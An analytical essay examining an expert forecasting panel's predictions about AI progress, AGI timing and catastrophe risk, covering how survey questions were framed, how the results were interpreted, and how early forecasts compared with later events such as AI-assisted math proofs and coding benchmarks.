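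For example, suppose Lena and Marco forecast the share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs. Lena's central estimate is 20% and Marco's is 40%, each with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of the outcome from the central estimate) of 10 percentage points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the average variance within their forecasts is 100. Their central estimates are each 10 points from the average of 30%, so disagreement adds another 100, which is half of the total variance of 200.

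Someone who consulted only Lena would therefore be overconfident, because the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 points, not 10. But settling Lena and Marco's disagreement would remove only half the variance. In the real survey, a quarter of experts gave a central estimate of 50% or more for this question, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

The experts' disagreement doesn't follow professional lines. The institute compared the four kinds of expert on many questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are sceptical and people in the industry are enthusiastic, but each group had 60 to 120 people whose forecasts varied widely, so modest differences would be hard to detect. Superforecasters did not differ significantly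 from experts on 69% of these forecasts and expected less progress on 26%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71%.

### What share of the panel will say "rapid"

The panel's most disputed result concerns three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write respectable short stories, and plan and book a family holiday, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people. Under "rapid progress", AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. "Moderate progress" lies between the two.

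The institute asked what percentage of panellists will, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it hadn't asked how likely each scenario was.

But as with Metaculus' question about alignment experts in 2029, a predicted share is not a probability. Three invented panellists could all enter 23%:

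| Panellist | Belief about the share who will choose "rapid" | Expected share | Chance that most will choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | It will be exactly 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Oscar | 23% chance that everyone will, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
| Petra | 30% chance that 70% will, otherwise 3% | 23% | 30% |

A critic compared the mistake to reading an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. The critic also pointed out that panellists might not know which number to enter. For example, a panellist might see a 51% chance of a leap so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect almost no progress. The expected share choosing "rapid" would then be 51%, but the most likely share would be 100%, and either would be a sensible answer.

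One of the white paper's authors defended the format, which lets the organisers reward good answers to a question with no objective answer. It resembles the reciprocal scoring used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The author also argued that the results can be read as the probability that reality will best match each scenario. This reading is correct for Oscar, who thinks the evidence will leave no room for disagreement. For other forecasters, the implied probability depends on how reliably they expect the panel to recognise rapid progress. A forecaster who expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it is the best match, and 20% to choose it when it isn't, would predict a 23% share while giving rapid progress only a 4% probability (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23). If those expectations are 50% and 5% instead, the same 23% share implies a 40% probability.

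The 23% is a probability in one sense, as the average expert's estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen panellist will pick "rapid" in 2030. Most readers would not have understood it that way, and the institute corrected its announcement in late November 2025. The white paper now also gives the 23% as a share of panellists.

The critic also complained that even the slowest scenario described fast progress. The critic thought it was close to AGI, and Metaculus forecasters didn't expect household robots with such skills until mid-2032. No option described a world in which AI stalls. The white paper's author replied that a panellist who expects a stall can still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists had the opposite objection, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

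The critic's view has held up poorly for intellectual work, since AI in mathematics had gone far beyond the slow scenario by the end of 2026. The view may still be right about robots, in which case no scenario will fit well and panellists will have to decide which skills matter most. The labels could also influence the answers whatever AI can do, since unsure panellists may favour "moderate" because it sounds safe. To test this, the institute could give a random half of the panel a version that includes a scenario with no progress since 2025.

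Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also criticised how the institute summarises the panel's views. It objected that a post about the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI forecasting than they do in the full report.

### A majority vote on AGI

In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. This is also a metaprediction question, but it avoids the problem with the scenarios because the answer is the probability of a definite event. Someone with beliefs like Nadia's, who is certain that 23% of the panel will say yes, should answer 0%, while someone with beliefs like Oscar's should answer 23%.

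The definition of AGI has two parts. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the institute's post describes the standard as "top human performance", which would be harder to reach.)

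The median expert gave majority agreement before 2100 an 80% chance and, if it happens, a central date of 2050. For a person who holds all the median views, multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance:

| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The condition matters even more for sceptics. Someone who sees only a 30% chance of agreement this century could still give 2050 as the median date, assuming agreement happens. Their overall chance for 2050 would be 15%, and it would not reach 50% this century. A conditional date leaves out doubt about whether AGI will arrive at all, which is often the main difference between sceptics and others.

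Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047. In the survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The new definition excludes physical work and some respondents were different, but a change this large probably also reflects what happened in AI over those three years.

The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050. Forecasters have to imagine a future panel and guess how quickly it will accept that AGI exists. If people keep raising their standards as AI improves, a majority might not agree until years after a system meets the written definition.

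The same wave included an easier-to-check forecast about the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, which tests AI systems, measures this at a set success rate, defining a task's length as the time a human expert needs to do it. The median expert expected a system with an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts of task length at that success rate were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public.

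When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 more doublings. If the experts' 2030 means the end of that year, each doubling would take more than three years, although the record had just doubled in less than three weeks. A single strong model can exaggerate the pace, but 2030 still looks late. Todd, a panel member, had forecast about six hours for the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

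### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' medians for these scenarios. The middle column, which assumes no scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

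| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but the forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%.

These estimates describe worlds with rapid and slow AI progress, which may also differ in other ways. Suppose the risk is 11% if countries are racing each other to build powerful systems and 1% if they aren't, however fast AI improves. Suppose also that a race makes rapid progress more likely, so that countries are racing in 90% of the worlds with rapid progress but only 10% of those with slow progress. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% under rapid progress and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% under slow progress. These figures match the experts'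 medians for 2100, yet in this example a government that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

The bias could also go the other way. Rapid progress might mean that developers found alignment fairly easy and had little reason to pause. In that case, speed itself would be more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

Panellists did give causal reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. So experts probably think speed adds to the danger, but the survey can't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from speed. The institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk.

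The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. A world with slow progress until then could still have AGI in 2045, and the 2% for 2100 includes whatever happens after 2030, so it is not an estimate of the risk if AI never becomes very powerful. It also isn't an estimate for a world in which AI has stalled, because AI in the slow scenario can do half of a freelancer's day-long software jobs.

Experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% under rapid progress. The institute divided each person's AI figure by their total, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Panellists who attributed more of the risk to AI argued that it will be involved in almost every route to disaster. If so, the share depends partly on what people count as "caused by AI". For example,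 if a terrorist used AI to design a virus that caused a pandemic, some people might blame AI and others the terrorist.

The next wave, in June and July, asked about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The same experts had given a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the rapid scenario. The two answers are consistent because a 10% chance of disaster hardly affects a median forecast, but a reader who sees only the life expectancy figure would miss the danger. The life expectancy forecasts also have the same causal problem as the risk estimates.

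AI systems give higher estimates of the risk than the panel does. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. It showed a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with the experts' 2% and 5%. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' good record on short-range questions is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are more accurate than the experts'.

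The institute's announcement of the dashboard also contrasts the experts' figures with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", so part of the contrast comes from comparing different events.

None of these questions is directly about alignment. In 2025, the institute listed "AI safety and alignment" among the panel's future topics, but none of the ten waves it has reported on so far seems to focus on the subject. Its dashboard has forecasts of harm from misaligned systems and the disempowerment of humanity, but they come from AI models instead of experts. Asking the panel whether the first AGI will pursue its developers' goals would fill a large gap, especially if the institute repeated the question every year.

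### Smaller harms

The institute also asked about a much less extreme event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

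Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it will happen by 2035, if it happens at all. Someone with the median expert's views would therefore put the overall chance by 2035 at 31%.

The public was less worried about this event than either group of forecasters. Yet college graduates surveyed after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given AI-caused extinction a median probability of 2%, about five times the superforecasters' figure. Those graduates were a different sample, but the contrast suggests that people without forecasting experience distinguish moderate harms from extreme ones less sharply than superforecasters do. People who mainly have a general feeling about AI may interpret questions about 50 deaths and about human extinction as both asking how dangerous AI is.

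Superforecasters were the group most likely to expect a serious accident, but also the most optimistic about AI's overall effect. In the previous wave, about 70% of them predicted that AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Many of them probably think that AI, like a new form of transport, can kill people and still be worth having.

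Another question shows how much resolution criteria can matter. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, so someone who had predicted that governments would soon start blocking access to powerful models got no credit for being largely right.

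### Forecasts against events

The panel has existed long enough that some of its forecasts can be compared with what happened. The clearest case is a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI will solve or substantially assist in solving one. For 2040, the median was 60%, with a quarter of experts giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

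They answered in August and September 2025. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge described discovering the proof while "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it and two others had confirmed that it proves the right statement.

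The question requires only that AI "substantially assist," not that it solve the problem alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so AI did not act alone here. An earlier result may already have been enough, because *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also one of the seven, in September.

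The median expert's 60% forecast for 2040 was reasonably good, since it rated the event more likely than not, but the event happened surprisingly early. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies about 7% for the 14 months between the survey and Alpöge's proof. Even an expert's forecast of 81% for 2040 implies only 12% for this period. Most people probably expected AI's chances to improve over time, which would make the implied figures lower still. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this forecast "woefully off".

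A year earlier, AI researchers had predicted an even later date for AI solving a long-standing open problem of this kind. Their median was about 2054 in AI Impacts' fourth survey, taken in December 2024 and since published, according to Todd.

The experts' coding forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that the best earlier models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them. Measured against those three, the advance was smaller than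 the jump in scores suggests, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

Todd lists other forecasts that were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only 23% of experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026.

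This record is good evidence that the panel underestimated AI, but it makes the error look larger than it is. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if it happens. If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 60% chance each by 2040, perhaps seven will have happened after 14 months, and all the resolved questions will be about events that came sooner than expected. The same applies to test scores, since the top score can beat a 2030 forecast in 2026 but can't fall short of it until 2030.

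Questions with a fixed early date don't have this bias. According to Todd, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The true figure was 5.7%, so this was also an underestimate, but a much milder one. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.
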